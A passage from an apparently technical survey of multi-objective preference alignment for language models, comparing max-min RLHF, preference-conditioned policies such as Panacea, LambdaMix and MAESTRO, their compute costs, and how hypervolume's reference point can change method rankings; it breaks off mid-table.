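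The minimum protected the worst-off group better than averaging in all four ranking rows, but in three of them it gave a lower mean across groups. With Llama on the global rankings, the mean was 0.451 under the minimum and 0.526 under averaging. APPA avoided that trade-off, with a mean of 0.536. It did less well on the US rankings with Gemma, where no form of reinforcement learning raised the worst-off group above its starting score. It also did less well with the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, whose mean on the US probabilities was 0.823 under the minimum and 0.780 under APPA.

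These scores measure agreement with a separate model's predictions of each group's answers, and the same predictions supplied the rewards in training. Predicting survey answers is also a very different task from writing replies. A single predicted distribution can be fairly close to several groups' answers at once. This may be why APPA could often improve the worst-off group's score and the mean together, although no rule could do so in the two-reply example.

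### When nobody knows the groups

All these rules need a list of groups. MaxMin-RLHF can infer which group each labeler belongs to. It sorted every labeler correctly after four rounds, but GPT-4 had simulated those labelers from distinct written profiles, and Chakraborty and colleagues had specified in the algorithm that there were two groups.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, had more trouble with a similar task. They simulated three groups of 20 raters. One group preferred concise replies, one detailed replies and one technical replies, and raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. Clustering only partly recovered the groups, with an agreement score of 0.44 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Training a separate reward model for each cluster still predicted the raters' choices much better than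 training one model on the pooled data.

| Group | Pooled reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Group 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Group 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. Gopinadh and colleagues describe group 1 as the majority and the others as minorities, but the groups had equal numbers of raters, so the results show the effect of conflicting preferences rather than group size. The reduction in the gap is uncertain because the test set had only about 240 comparisons, or 80 per group, which gives the difference between two groups a standard error of about 8 points. The worst-served group also changed, from group 2 to group 1. The overall gain of 21 points is much clearer, but it applies only to the reward models, as the study didn't train a language model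 on them.

The number of groups matters especially for max-min. With too few, two communities share a reward model and the smaller one's preferences are averaged away, as in ordinary RLHF. With too many, each reward model has little data, and the group with the noisiest model may always be treated as the worst-off. Demographic labels aren't enough to define the groups, because people in the same category can want different things.

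Personalization is the main alternative. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple, 2026) describes a method that keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each cluster of users and scores each new reply relative to its own cluster's history. A moderate reward can then count as a success for users who are hard to please, without taking anything from the others. In a test of predicting which of four films a user would watch next, accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 63.8% under the standard normalization. Every user must still be assigned to a cluster during training, and the method works because each user gets a separate reply. Separate replies don't resolve a disagreement about whether a chatbot should explain how to make a weapon, because the people who want a refusal are worried about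 what other users will be told.

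## Training one model for every preference vector

If different users can get different replies, a developer doesn't have to choose one trade-off for everyone. But MORLHF and MODPO need a training run and a stored model for every preference vector, and a user whose vector lies between two trained vectors has to accept the nearest model. Supporters of conditioned policies argue that one model should learn the whole Pareto front. A conditioned policy $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,\mathbf{w})$ takes the vector as an input, so a user can change the trade-off by changing the vector, without retraining.

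### The common recipe

Most of these methods repeat the same four steps.

1. Sample a preference vector $\mathbf{w}$ from a distribution $p$ over all possible vectors.
2. Give $\mathbf{w}$ to the model, either through its parameters or in the prompt.
3. Evaluate the model on the objectives combined according to the same $\mathbf{w}$.
4. Update the shared parameters and return to step 1.

With a weighted sum, training solves

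$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim p}\big[\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{J}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\cdot,\mathbf{w}))\big].$$

A model with unlimited capacity could fit each vector separately. Its optimum at every vector would be $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$, and $p$ wouldn't matter as long as it covered all the vectors. Panacea's theorem about recovering the whole front relies on this capacity. In a real network, the vectors share parameters, so training at one vector also changes the replies at others.

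### Putting the vector in the parameters

A hypernetwork outputs parameters for another network. In principle, it could turn each preference vector into a complete language model, but Zhong and colleagues consider this infeasible for models with billions of parameters. HyperDPO, a DPO-based method, makes the idea feasible by using a hypernetwork to produce only a small set of conditioning parameters.

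Panacea starts from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. Panacea writes the correction in the form of a singular value decomposition, $W = W_0 + U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is diagonal, and puts the preference vector on the diagonal:

$$\Sigma = \operatorname{diag}(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k,\; s\,w_1,\dots,s\,w_m).$$

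Multiplying this out gives

$$W = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top + \sum_{i=1}^{m} s\,w_i\,u_{k+i}v_{k+i}^\top.$$

The first sum is the same for every user. The second sum adds one direction in parameter space for each objective, scaled in proportion to that objective's weight. The experiments used $k=8$, so with two objectives each matrix has eight shared directions and two that depend on the user's weights.

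The scale $s$ is necessary because the learned singular values $\sigma_i$ were usually between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$, while preference weights go up to 1. Without rescaling, the second sum would be much larger than the first. The singular values also vary in size between matrices, so each matrix has its own learned $s$. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the scale in advance, every value they tried from 1 down to $10^{-5}$ gave a much worse front.

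Panacea's main baseline was rewarded soups. When trained with reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, Panacea had a hypervolume of 915 on one base model, compared with 517 for rewarded soups, and 840 compared with 519 on another. With conciseness as a third objective, most of the soups' scores bunched in one corner, while Panacea's were spread fairly evenly.

In 2024, Panacea also set a record for the number of objectives by training Llama 3 8B on ten, including humour, formality, creativity and sycophancy. The researchers prompted the same model to write replies in each style, then trained Panacea to imitate them by supervised fine-tuning, without reward models or reinforcement learning. They evaluated it at 715 preference vectors. Its hypervolume was 0.12, compared with 0.01 for the soups.

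Much of that ratio comes from the number of dimensions. A ten-dimensional cube with a volume of 0.12 has sides of about 0.81, and one with a volume of 0.01 has sides of about 0.63. In the three-dimensional version of the test, the volumes were 0.50 and 0.29, or sides of about 0.79 and 0.66. Panacea's lead on a typical objective was therefore only slightly larger with ten objectives than with three. The scores measure how well the model predicts text in each style, so they don't show that it could balance ten conflicting rewards.

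Conditional Language Policy (Wang, Kidambi et al., 2024) is a more general framework for conditioning the parameters. It keeps several copies of some of the model's parameters and combines them according to the preference vector. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), these parameters are in the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another.

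### One adapter for each objective

A recent method, LambdaMix, gives each objective a whole low-rank adapter instead of a single direction. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, add the adapters to the frozen model in proportion to the weights:

$$W(\mathbf{w}) = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,B_iA_i,$$

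where $r$ is the adapters' rank and $\alpha$ a constant. Rewarded soups also mixes models in proportion to the weights, but it trains them separately. LambdaMix trains the adapters together, on replies that they produced together, using GRPO with GDPO's separate normalization of each reward.

In LambdaMix, the preference vector sets both the mixture of adapters that generates the replies and the weights on the rewards. To test whether both uses are necessary, Karouzos and Aletras fixed the mixture, the weights or both at (0.5, 0.5) during training, then evaluated every version at the same eleven mixtures. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5 9B on safety prompts. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest average score across the eleven mixtures.

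| What varied in training | Hypervolume | Range in helpfulness | Range in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward weights | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Mixture only | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Varying only the reward weights or only the mixture was no better than varying neither. If the reward weights are fixed, training pushes every mixture towards the same compromise. If the mixture is fixed, the model has no information about which weights will be used to score it, so it learns to do well under the average weights. Hypervolume should also be read with caution, because the gaps were small and a model that barely adjusts to its user's preferences can still score 0.82.

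### Putting the vector in the prompt

The alternative is to state the weights in the prompt and train the model to follow them, which leaves its architecture unchanged. MO-ODPO, by Gupta and colleagues (2025), does this with DPO. Lee and colleagues explain that MO-ODPO rescales each reward to roughly 0 to 1 before weighting because the reward that varies most would otherwise nearly always decide which of the model's two replies counts as better.

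Multi-Objective Control (MOC) instead trains with PPO. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, put each weight after a marker for its objective at the start of the prompt. They also add a term that penalizes the model if its rewards don't match the requested weights:

$$\max_\theta\; c_1\,\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{J} \;-\; c_2\,\max\!\big(0,\; \text{MSE}(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}],\mathbf{w}) - \phi\big).$$

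MSE is the mean squared error between the average reward vector and the preference vector, and $\phi = 0.1$ is the error allowed without penalty. The coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ come from solving MGDA's shortest-combination problem on advantages instead of gradients, as in PAMA.

The penalty helps most when a weighted sum doesn't determine a trade-off. In a toy task, an agent divides its time between fishing and gathering wood, and the Pareto front is a straight line. Agents trained on weighted sums tended to neglect one activity, while MOC's single agent stayed close to the requested ratios.

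But the penalty can also work against the rewards. He et al. normalize each reward so that an average reply scores 1 and a reply two standard deviations below average scores 0. At weights of (0.5, 0.5), the target is one standard deviation below average on both objectives. At (1, 0), it is average on the first and two standard deviations below average on the second, even if the second score could be raised without lowering the first. The weighted sum has to counteract the penalty's pull toward these targets.

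The two terms together worked much better than either alone. He et al. trained Qwen2.5 7B on helpfulness and harmlessness and measured control with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when the trade-offs follow the order of the weights exactly.

| Training objective | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum and penalty | 10.9 | 0.96 |
| Weighted sum only | 6.3 | 0.56 |
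| Penalty only | 1.9 | 0.02 |

On Llama-2 7B, MOC had a hypervolume of 14.2 for humour and helpfulness, against 6.8 for MORLHF. The scores for harmlessness and helpfulness were closer, at 10.2 and 9.0. MOC had eleven preference vectors and MORLHF had five, which favours MOC because extra points can only increase the hypervolume. MORLHF matched MOC's perfect tau on both pairs, although He and colleagues claim better control than all their baselines. MOC kept its perfect tau on preference vectors absent from its training set. These all lay between vectors it had seen, so the test shows that the model interpolates smoothly.

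### Why the sampling distribution matters

Every method in this family requires a choice of which preference vectors to train on. They are usually sampled from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random weights that sum to one. With two objectives, the distribution has two parameters, $(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)$. Equal parameters above 1 make balanced vectors more likely, equal parameters below 1 make vectors that put most of the weight on one objective more likely, and (1, 1) makes every vector equally likely. At (5, 5), only 4% of sampled vectors put more than 80% of the weight on one objective, compared with 40% at (1, 1) and 59% at (0.5, 0.5).

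In tests from October 2026, Lee and colleagues found that sampling preference vectors with parameters (5, 5) worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness but collapsed the Pareto front for humour and helpfulness. Sampling with (0.5, 0.5) restored the front. They also report that MO-ODPO's best setting was 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another, and that Wang, Kidambi and colleagues had also found prompt conditioning sensitive to the sampling distribution.

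Maximizing the average score across preference vectors can favor a model that neglects some of them. Suppose 10% of the vectors are hard to serve. One model has a weighted score of 0.6 on the easy vectors and 0.5 on the hard ones, while a second scores 0.7 and 0.4. The second has the higher average, 0.67 against 0.59, so maximizing the average selects it even though it serves the hard vectors worse. A different distribution of vectors could reverse the choice, but a developer doesn't know in advance which vectors will be hard. Zhong and colleagues noticed that Panacea learned harmlessness quickly and helpfulness later, and suggested adjusting the sampling during training accordingly.

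### How MAESTRO works

Lee and colleagues developed this idea into MAESTRO, which moves the distribution towards the vectors that the current model serves worst. It solves

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim\text{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{J}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\cdot,\mathbf{w}))\big].$$

This applies the max-min objective to preference vectors instead of groups. The model receives the vector as a sentence, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. Training starts from a uniform distribution and repeats these steps.

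1. Sample eight prompts and preference vectors, and have the model reply.
2. Turn each reward into a smoothed rank between 0 and 1 within the batch, so that no objective dominates through its scale, and compute each reply's weighted score $R_j$.
3. Estimate how the expected score would change with each Dirichlet parameter:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}(R_j-\bar R)\,\frac{\partial \log p_\alpha(\mathbf{w}_j)}{\partial\alpha_i}.$$

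4. Multiply $\alpha_i$ by $\exp(-\eta\,\hat g_i)$, which makes low-scoring vectors more likely. Keep it between 0.001 and 100.
5. Sample 64 prompts with vectors from the new distribution, and update the model by PPO on the weighted sum of the objectives' advantages.

The upper limit in step 4 prevents the distribution from shrinking to a single vector. Without it, the model would train only on the current worst-case vector and switch whenever another vector became the worst.

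A low weighted score doesn't always mean the model could do better on that preference vector, though. In the original A/B/C example, where B scores (0.7, 0.7), the best possible weighted sum is 1 at either end of the front but only 0.7 in the middle. Even a perfect model would therefore score lowest at balanced vectors, and MAESTRO would keep sampling them although the model could not improve there. The worst-group loss has the same weakness when a group's preferences are noisy. The gap between the model's score and the best achievable score would be a better measure, but estimating it would require a separate run for each vector.

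Lee and colleagues found that the distribution concentrated on balanced vectors, which is puzzling because balanced sampling had collapsed the front for humour and helpfulness. This may be because the distribution shifts towards balanced vectors only after the model has learned to respond to extreme ones. A model that ignores the vector has the same expected rank score at every vector, so nothing pushes the distribution away from its uniform starting point. LambdaMix follows the opposite schedule, starting with balanced weights and gradually widening the range.

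### MAESTRO's fronts and ablations

The experiments used LLaMA-2-7B with LoRA. The table shows averages over five seeds on BeaverTails. The worst score is a method's lowest weighted reward across the preference vectors, and the gap is the difference between its highest and lowest. Bone Soups is a version of rewarded soups that trains models on mixtures of rewards before averaging the models.

| Method | Harmless–helpful: hypervolume | Worst score | Gap | Humour–helpful: hypervolume | Worst score | Gap |
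|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 2.03 | 5.54 | 0.35 | 2.00 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 2.00 | 6.98 | 0.67 | 1.82 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 2.16 | 4.55 | −0.05 | 2.31 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 4.46 | 0.20 | 1.35 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 1.16 | 8.87 | 1.08 | 1.11 |

Of the methods compared, MAESTRO has the best result in every column and used the least training compute. Its fronts also matched or exceeded those of MORLHF. MAESTRO has both a small gap and the highest worst score. The gap alone would be weak evidence, because a model that ignored the preference vector could also have a small one.

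MAESTRO's advantage was smaller on other tasks. On Anthropic's data, its front for humour and helpfulness was roughly level with Bone Soups'. On Reddit summaries, the two had almost the same hypervolume (1.48 and 1.47), and Bone Soups had the better worst score. The two rewards in that task barely conflict, so there is little trade-off to learn. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO produced nearly the same summaries for every preference vector, and even separate MORLHF models hardly differed from one another.

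In ablations to isolate the effect of the adaptive distribution, Lee and colleagues replaced it with fixed distributions at (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (5, 5). On harmlessness and helpfulness, (5, 5) was the best fixed choice and MAESTRO improved on it only modestly, so most of MAESTRO's lead over other methods on that pair probably comes from training a prompted model directly with PPO. On humour and helpfulness, (5, 5) was the worst choice and MAESTRO did substantially better than all three. The adaptive distribution is therefore most useful as a replacement for a search over fixed settings, and training with it sometimes reaches a front that none of the simple settings reach.

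Other changes had smaller effects. Using known reward ranges instead of ranks in step 2 made little difference. Removing the descriptions of the objectives from the prompt reduced coverage at the ends of the front.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned to follow weights in general. They prompted a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness to balance humour and helpfulness instead, and then did the reverse. The model covered most of a front, with a range four to five times that of the starting model under the same prompts. The two pairs share helpfulness, so each test introduced only one new objective. Still, a model that stores the trade-off in parameters for particular objectives cannot be prompted to balance a new one.

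### A spread of policies without stated preferences

All these methods assume that users can express what they want as weights. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) avoid this assumption in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*. Their *hypervolume maximization method* (HaM) trains $K$ different policies and lets people choose among the results, which is often easier than stating weights.

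The policies share one network and differ only in the final layer, or head, that turns its internal state into next-token probabilities. Training maximizes the hypervolume of all the heads together. If two heads score $(a_1,b_1)$ and $(a_2,b_2)$, the hypervolume is

$$a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 - \min(a_1,a_2)\min(b_1,b_2).$$

The last term subtracts the overlap, so two identical heads count once. Heads at (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) cover an area of 0.45, while two heads at (0.6, 0.6) cover 0.36. The general formula has one term for every nonempty subset of heads, or 31 terms for the five heads in the main experiments.

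The scores in this formula measure how probable each head makes the replies in a fixed dataset, with more weight on high-reward replies, rather than the average reward of the head's own replies. HaM therefore trains the heads to imitate different examples, and any spread in their rewards has to come from those differences.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested HaM against Rewards-in-Context and supervised training on weighted sums, using OPT models with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. HaM's front dominated both baselines in all three settings for harmlessness and humour, but in only one of three for harmlessness and helpfulness. The plots treat each combination of a head and a cluster of prompts as a separate point, so some of the spread reflects differences between prompts, which no user can select. HaM also did poorly in the later comparison with MOPO.

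HaM suits a developer who wants to offer a few assistants to choose from. It can't produce a trade-off that falls between those of two heads, and because the heads aren't assigned preferences, the developer has to find out after training what each one does.

### Can one model hold every trade-off?

A model of fixed size may lack the capacity to learn every behaviour from refusing to giving full instructions. Lee and colleagues' guarantee requires one model to come close to the best score at every preference vector. They also note that some researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning train a population of policies, arguing that conditioning scales poorly with the number of objectives.

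So far, the results mostly favour sharing one model across preferences. Panacea beat eleven separate models, and MAESTRO at least matched MORLHF. On Qwen3.5 9B, LambdaMix at equal weights scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, while the best specialist model scored 5.04 and 7.75. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the objectives are mutually beneficial, since training for one trade-off also teaches skills useful for others.

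An exactly optimized specialist could not score lower than a shared model at the preference weights it was trained for, so these results show only that sharing did less damage than whatever limited the separate runs. They don't show that a shared model's capacity is unlimited, and other results suggest that it isn't. With three objectives, MOC's average tau was 0.66, although that was twice the figure for Rewards-in-Context. On Olmo 3 7B, the hierarchical-experts method, which combines separately trained adapters, had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix on both tasks tested.

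The same experiments give conflicting results on where the vector should enter the model. Lee and colleagues' prompted model beat Panacea, while Karouzos and Aletras found that mixing adapters beat both a prompted model and Panacea. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Panacea also had a lower hypervolume than rewarded soups, a baseline it had beaten easily in 2024. Both teams reimplemented Panacea for their own training setups, so these rankings partly reflect the implementations.

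### Does the model follow small changes in the weights?

Users may also find that changing the weights does very little. On Qwen3.5 9B, the scores for Karouzos and Aletras's version of prompt conditioning varied by only 0.30 in helpfulness and 0.38 in harmlessness across the whole range of weights, and their versions of Panacea and MOC responded even less. When the weight on an objective rose by 0.1, the prompted model's average score on it fell in five of the 20 cases, compared with one for LambdaMix.

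But a conditioned model can respond strongly and predictably to changes in the preference weights. On a task that combined maths problems with formatting rules, raising LambdaMix's weight on accuracy from 0 to 1 increased Qwen3.6 27B's accuracy from 47% to 95% and reduced its compliance with the rules from 98% to 75%. Each of the eleven settings gave a distinct trade-off, and the trade-offs followed the order of the weights.

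A flat response can also be correct. In the A/B/C example, reply B is best over a wide range of weights, and objectives that hardly conflict leave little to adjust. Developers can check by training a few separate models, each for a different set of weights. If those models behave differently from one another but the conditioned model behaves the same at all of those weights, the conditioning has failed.

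The KL penalty can add to the problem. If a model with two objectives ignored the vector, it would in effect train on equal weights, so each reward would count half as much against the penalty as in a single-objective run. Lee and colleagues got better fronts when they reduced the penalty to compensate. But they also allowed the model to drift further from the reference policy, which may explain part of the gain.

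### Requests for the unsafe end

A single model that covers the whole Pareto front includes the setting where harmlessness has no weight. A developer who trains separate models can withhold the one trained at that setting, but a conditioned model contains all of the settings. Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge that users could lower the weight on harmlessness and get more harmful replies. They recommend testing the available preference settings before deployment and restricting them where needed.

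If a developer lets users choose any harmlessness weight from 0.5 to 1, that minimum doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety, because a weight's effect depends on the rewards' scales and on the prompt. In one of Karouzos and Aletras's examples, LambdaMix's reply to a prompt about manipulation techniques in marketing scored 10.6 for harmlessness with all the weight on that objective and 7.8 with none, but equal weights gave the least harmless of the three replies, at 5.8. A developer therefore has to test settings throughout the permitted range.

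Some designs also make the restriction easier to enforce. With LambdaMix, the developer can set the mixture outside the conversation or permanently merge one approved mixture into the model. If the preference weights are written in the prompt, a user may be able to add a competing instruction. Neither design protects a model whose adapters anyone can download, since whoever runs it can choose the mixture.

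## What a Pareto front costs and how much of it is covered

The usual argument for a conditioned policy is that separate models require too many resources. How many depends on whether a developer counts training runs, stored models or the compute needed to generate a reply, because these don't all grow at the same rate. In the table, $N$ is the number of preference vectors to serve and $m$ is the number of objectives.

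| Approach | Training runs | Models stored | Forward passes per token | Reward scores per training reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run per vector (MORLHF) | $N$ | $N$ | 1 | $m$ |
| One expert per objective, merged weights | $m$ | $m$ | 1 | 1 |
| One expert per objective, mixed outputs | $m$ | $m$ | $m$ | 1 |
| One conditioned policy | 1 | 1 | 1 | $m$ |

With two objectives, eleven vectors and one reply to each of 30,000 training prompts, MORLHF needs 660,000 reward scores. Two single-objective experts need 60,000 in total, as does one conditioned policy.

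Mixing outputs saves training but uses more resources for every reply. In tests by Li and colleagues with three objectives on Llama-2 7B, multi-objective decoding used 3.1 times the inference resources of a single model, compared with 1.23 times for their hierarchical-experts method and 1.0 times for merged weights. However, merging requires a server to build a merged version for every vector its users choose.

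Li and colleagues also list zero trained models for both expert approaches, because these approaches start from single-objective models that others have already trained. They acknowledge that such models may not exist for a new objective.

### How the number of vectors grows

If the weights move in steps of $1/k$, the number of preference vectors is

$$N = \binom{k+m-1}{m-1}.$$

| Objectives | Steps of 0.1 | Steps of 0.2 | Steps of 0.25 |
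|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 66 | 21 | 15 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 126 | 70 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 2,002 | 715 |

With low-rank adapters, a small grid takes little storage. The storage figures from Li and colleagues imply about 0.16 billion parameters per adapter, so eleven adapters add about a quarter to the size of a 7-billion-parameter model. But 92,378 adapters would hold almost 15 trillion parameters.

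A coarser grid takes less compute to evaluate but leaves out some kinds of user. Zhong and colleagues evaluated their ten-objective model in steps of 0.25. At that step size, a vector can give weight to at most four objectives, so none of the 715 test vectors represents a user who cares about five qualities, or about all ten equally. Even with steps of 0.1, only one of the 92,378 vectors gives every objective some weight.

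Lee and colleagues, citing a 1997 paper by Das and Dennis, point out that evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced trade-offs either. A grid can include many runs on weight vectors with nearly the same optimum and none in a narrow range where the optimum changes quickly. Mukherjee and colleagues add that two runs with quite different weights may still reach similar local maxima, because each run is optimized independently.

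### When a few models are enough

A developer can avoid training a model for every preference vector in a grid if a reliable rule gives the optimal models between those already trained. Multi-objective decoding approximates such a rule because the optimal models for the individual objectives determine the optimal model for every preference vector, but merging model parameters isn't guaranteed to produce that optimum.

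In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) tested the common practice of merging experts in exactly the proportions the user asks for. Compared with the best available proportions, this left up to 24.7% of the attainable utility unused, with the largest loss on a summarization task. They argue that the best proportions also depend on the prompt, because a safe question and a risky one have different fronts.

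The method keeps the experts frozen and trains small gating networks, which use the model's internal state at each layer to set the mix of experts there. An evolutionary algorithm recombines and mutates these networks and keeps the ones that add most to the hypervolume. When a user states a preference, the system picks the stored network with the highest measured utility for that preference. The method had the highest hypervolume among the adjustable methods on all three tasks, but the search has to generate and score replies for every candidate network in each round.

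The last step works without the rest of the method. A developer who has a table of scores for merged models can give each user the model that scores best under that user's weights, even if the model was merged in proportions that differ from those weights. This needs no further training, but the choice is limited by the quality of the scores and of the prompts used to produce them.

A conditioned policy needs only one training run, but it has to generalize to weight vectors it wasn't trained on. With ten objectives and 30,000 training prompts, each paired with one vector, training would cover fewer vectors than the 0.1 grid contains.

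Training a set of policies directly for hypervolume, as Mukherjee and colleagues do, doesn't scale to a fine grid in its basic form. The exact formula has 31 terms for five policies, 2,047 for eleven and about $7\times10^{19}$ for 66. Their paper also describes a random approximation whose computation grows linearly with the number of policies but exponentially with the number of objectives. They didn't need it for the five policies in their main experiments.

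### GPU hours on BeaverTails

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues reported how much compute six methods used to train LLaMA-2-7B for harmlessness and helpfulness on an 80 GB A100 GPU. The last column shows the total divided by the number of runs.

| Method | Runs | GPU hours | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 11 | 101.94 | 9.27 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 18.53 | 9.27 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.78 | at least 9.39 |
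| Rewards-in-Context | 1, in several stages | 20.12 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 1 | 20.37 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 | 8.95 |

One MAESTRO run takes about as many GPU hours as one MORLHF run. MAESTRO's elevenfold saving comes almost entirely from doing one run instead of eleven, so a developer who wanted a single fixed trade-off would save almost nothing. If each run took equally long, MORLHF would need about 612 GPU hours for the 66 vectors of the three-objective grid and about 9,300 for the 1,001 vectors for five objectives.

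These totals leave out tuning. Lee and colleagues tried three learning rates for Panacea, which would have taken about 61 GPU hours if every attempt had taken as long as the final one. Bone Soups has a setting that determines which reward mixtures its experts train on, so each new value requires training new experts. The front collapsed at 0.6, the value recommended by the developers of Bone Soups, and Lee and colleagues used 0.7. MAESTRO took its main training settings from the soup methods but also has its own, one of which differs between two and three objectives.

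They also leave out the reward models, which were public and already trained. Anyone with a new objective would first have to collect labels and train a reward model, and that work could be a large share of the total for a single conditioned policy.

The methods also trained for different lengths of time. MAESTRO made one pass through the data, while Lee and colleagues attribute the longer training times of Panacea and Rewards-in-Context to extra epochs or stages. The comparison therefore shows how long each method took as they ran it, but not which would produce the best front given the same training time, such as 9 or 20 hours.

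Hours are even harder to compare when the hardware differs. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* reports 5.7 hours for MODPO on three workers with about 7 GB of memory each, and 3.4 hours for Rewards-in-Context on two workers with about 11 GB each. MODPO took 1.7 times as long but used 2.5 times as many worker-hours. It was also slower than ordinary RLHF, which took 5.1 hours on three workers. Earlier comparisons, however, had found that MODPO needed less than a third of MORLHF's GPU hours.

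### Hypervolume depends on where the measuring starts

A Pareto front that takes little compute to produce is useful only if it covers the trade-offs people might choose. Hypervolume is the usual measure of coverage, but the choice of reference point can determine which front scores higher. The table uses the three models at (0.9, 0.3), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.9).

| Reference point | All three models | Without the middle model | Without one end model |
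|---|---|---|---|
| (0.24, 0.24) | 0.236 | 0.076 (−68%) | 0.224 (−5%) |
| (0, 0) | 0.61 | 0.45 (−26%) | 0.55 (−10%) |
| (−1, −1) | 3.41 | 3.25 (−5%) | 3.15 (−8%) |

The middle model adds an area of 0.16 in every row, but an end model's own contribution rises from 0.012 to 0.26 as the reference point moves away, because the rectangles at the ends get longer. Using the reference points in the first two rows, a developer who could keep only two models would keep the middle model and an end model. Using the one in the third row, the developer would keep both end models. *Hypervolume-Optimal μ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions* (2021) describes the same effect with three objectives. In an example from *Dominance Move* (2017), where lower scores are better, a small shift in the reference point, from (11, 9) to (10, 11), reverses the ranking of two sets.

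A common convention, followed in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), is to place the reference point a tenth of the range beyond the worst score on each objective among the nondominated solutions. The first row uses this convention. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) recommends a more distant point if the people choosing a solution care most about the extremes.

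Lee and colleagues also place the reference point a tenth of the range beyond the worst score, but they use the worst score of any method at any vector. One bad baseline can therefore change how the other methods compare. Adding a model scoring (−1, −1) to the example would move the reference point to (−1.19, −1.19), and losing the middle model would then reduce the hypervolume by 4% instead of 68%.

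Hypervolume also depends on the scale of the rewards. Zhong and colleagues multiplied their reward models' outputs by 5 to match the scale of a public model. With two objectives, hypervolume is an area, so this makes it 25 times as large, provided the reference point is rescaled too. Hypervolumes from different papers, such as Panacea's 915 and MAESTRO's 10.59, can't be compared.

The choice of reference point also affects training when hypervolume is the objective. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) explains that, for a fixed number of solutions, the reference point determines which parts of the front the best set covers. In the method of Mukherjee and colleagues, a tunable constant sets the likelihood that counts as zero, so it acts as the reference point even though it looks like normalization.

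### What the other measures miss

Hypervolume also ignores which preference vector produced which point. Other measures fill some of the gaps:

- The inner product is the average of $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{J}$ over the test vectors, where $\mathbf{J}$ is the score the model reaches when asked for $\mathbf{w}$.
- The worst-served preference is the lowest of those weighted scores.
- Sparsity is the average squared distance between neighbouring points on the front, divided by the number of objectives. Lower is supposed to be better.
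- Spacing is the standard deviation of each point's distance to its nearest neighbour. Lower is again supposed to be better.

Suppose three users ask for (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). The table compares a system that gives each user the right model, one that swaps the models for the first and third users, and one that gives all three the middle model. The reference point for the hypervolume is (0, 0).

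| System | Hypervolume | Inner product | Worst-served | Sparsity | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right model for each user | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ends swapped | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Middle model for everyone | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

The first and second systems have the same hypervolume, and the first and third have the same worst-served score. Sparsity ranks the third system ahead because its models are identical, which leaves no gaps between them.

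The evenness of a front matters only once the front has been shown to cover a wide range of trade-offs and reach high rewards. When Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-2 with reinforcement learning, rewarded soups had better sparsity than Panacea (890 against 5,333) and better spacing (90 against 276), but a much lower hypervolume (519 against 840).

### Objectives that barely conflict

A front may also be short because the objectives conflict little. To measure how much two objectives conflict before any multi-objective training, Lee and colleagues scored the starting model's replies with both reward models and counted how often the two models ranked a pair of replies the same way. Unrelated scores would agree 50% of the time.

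| Objectives and data | Agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
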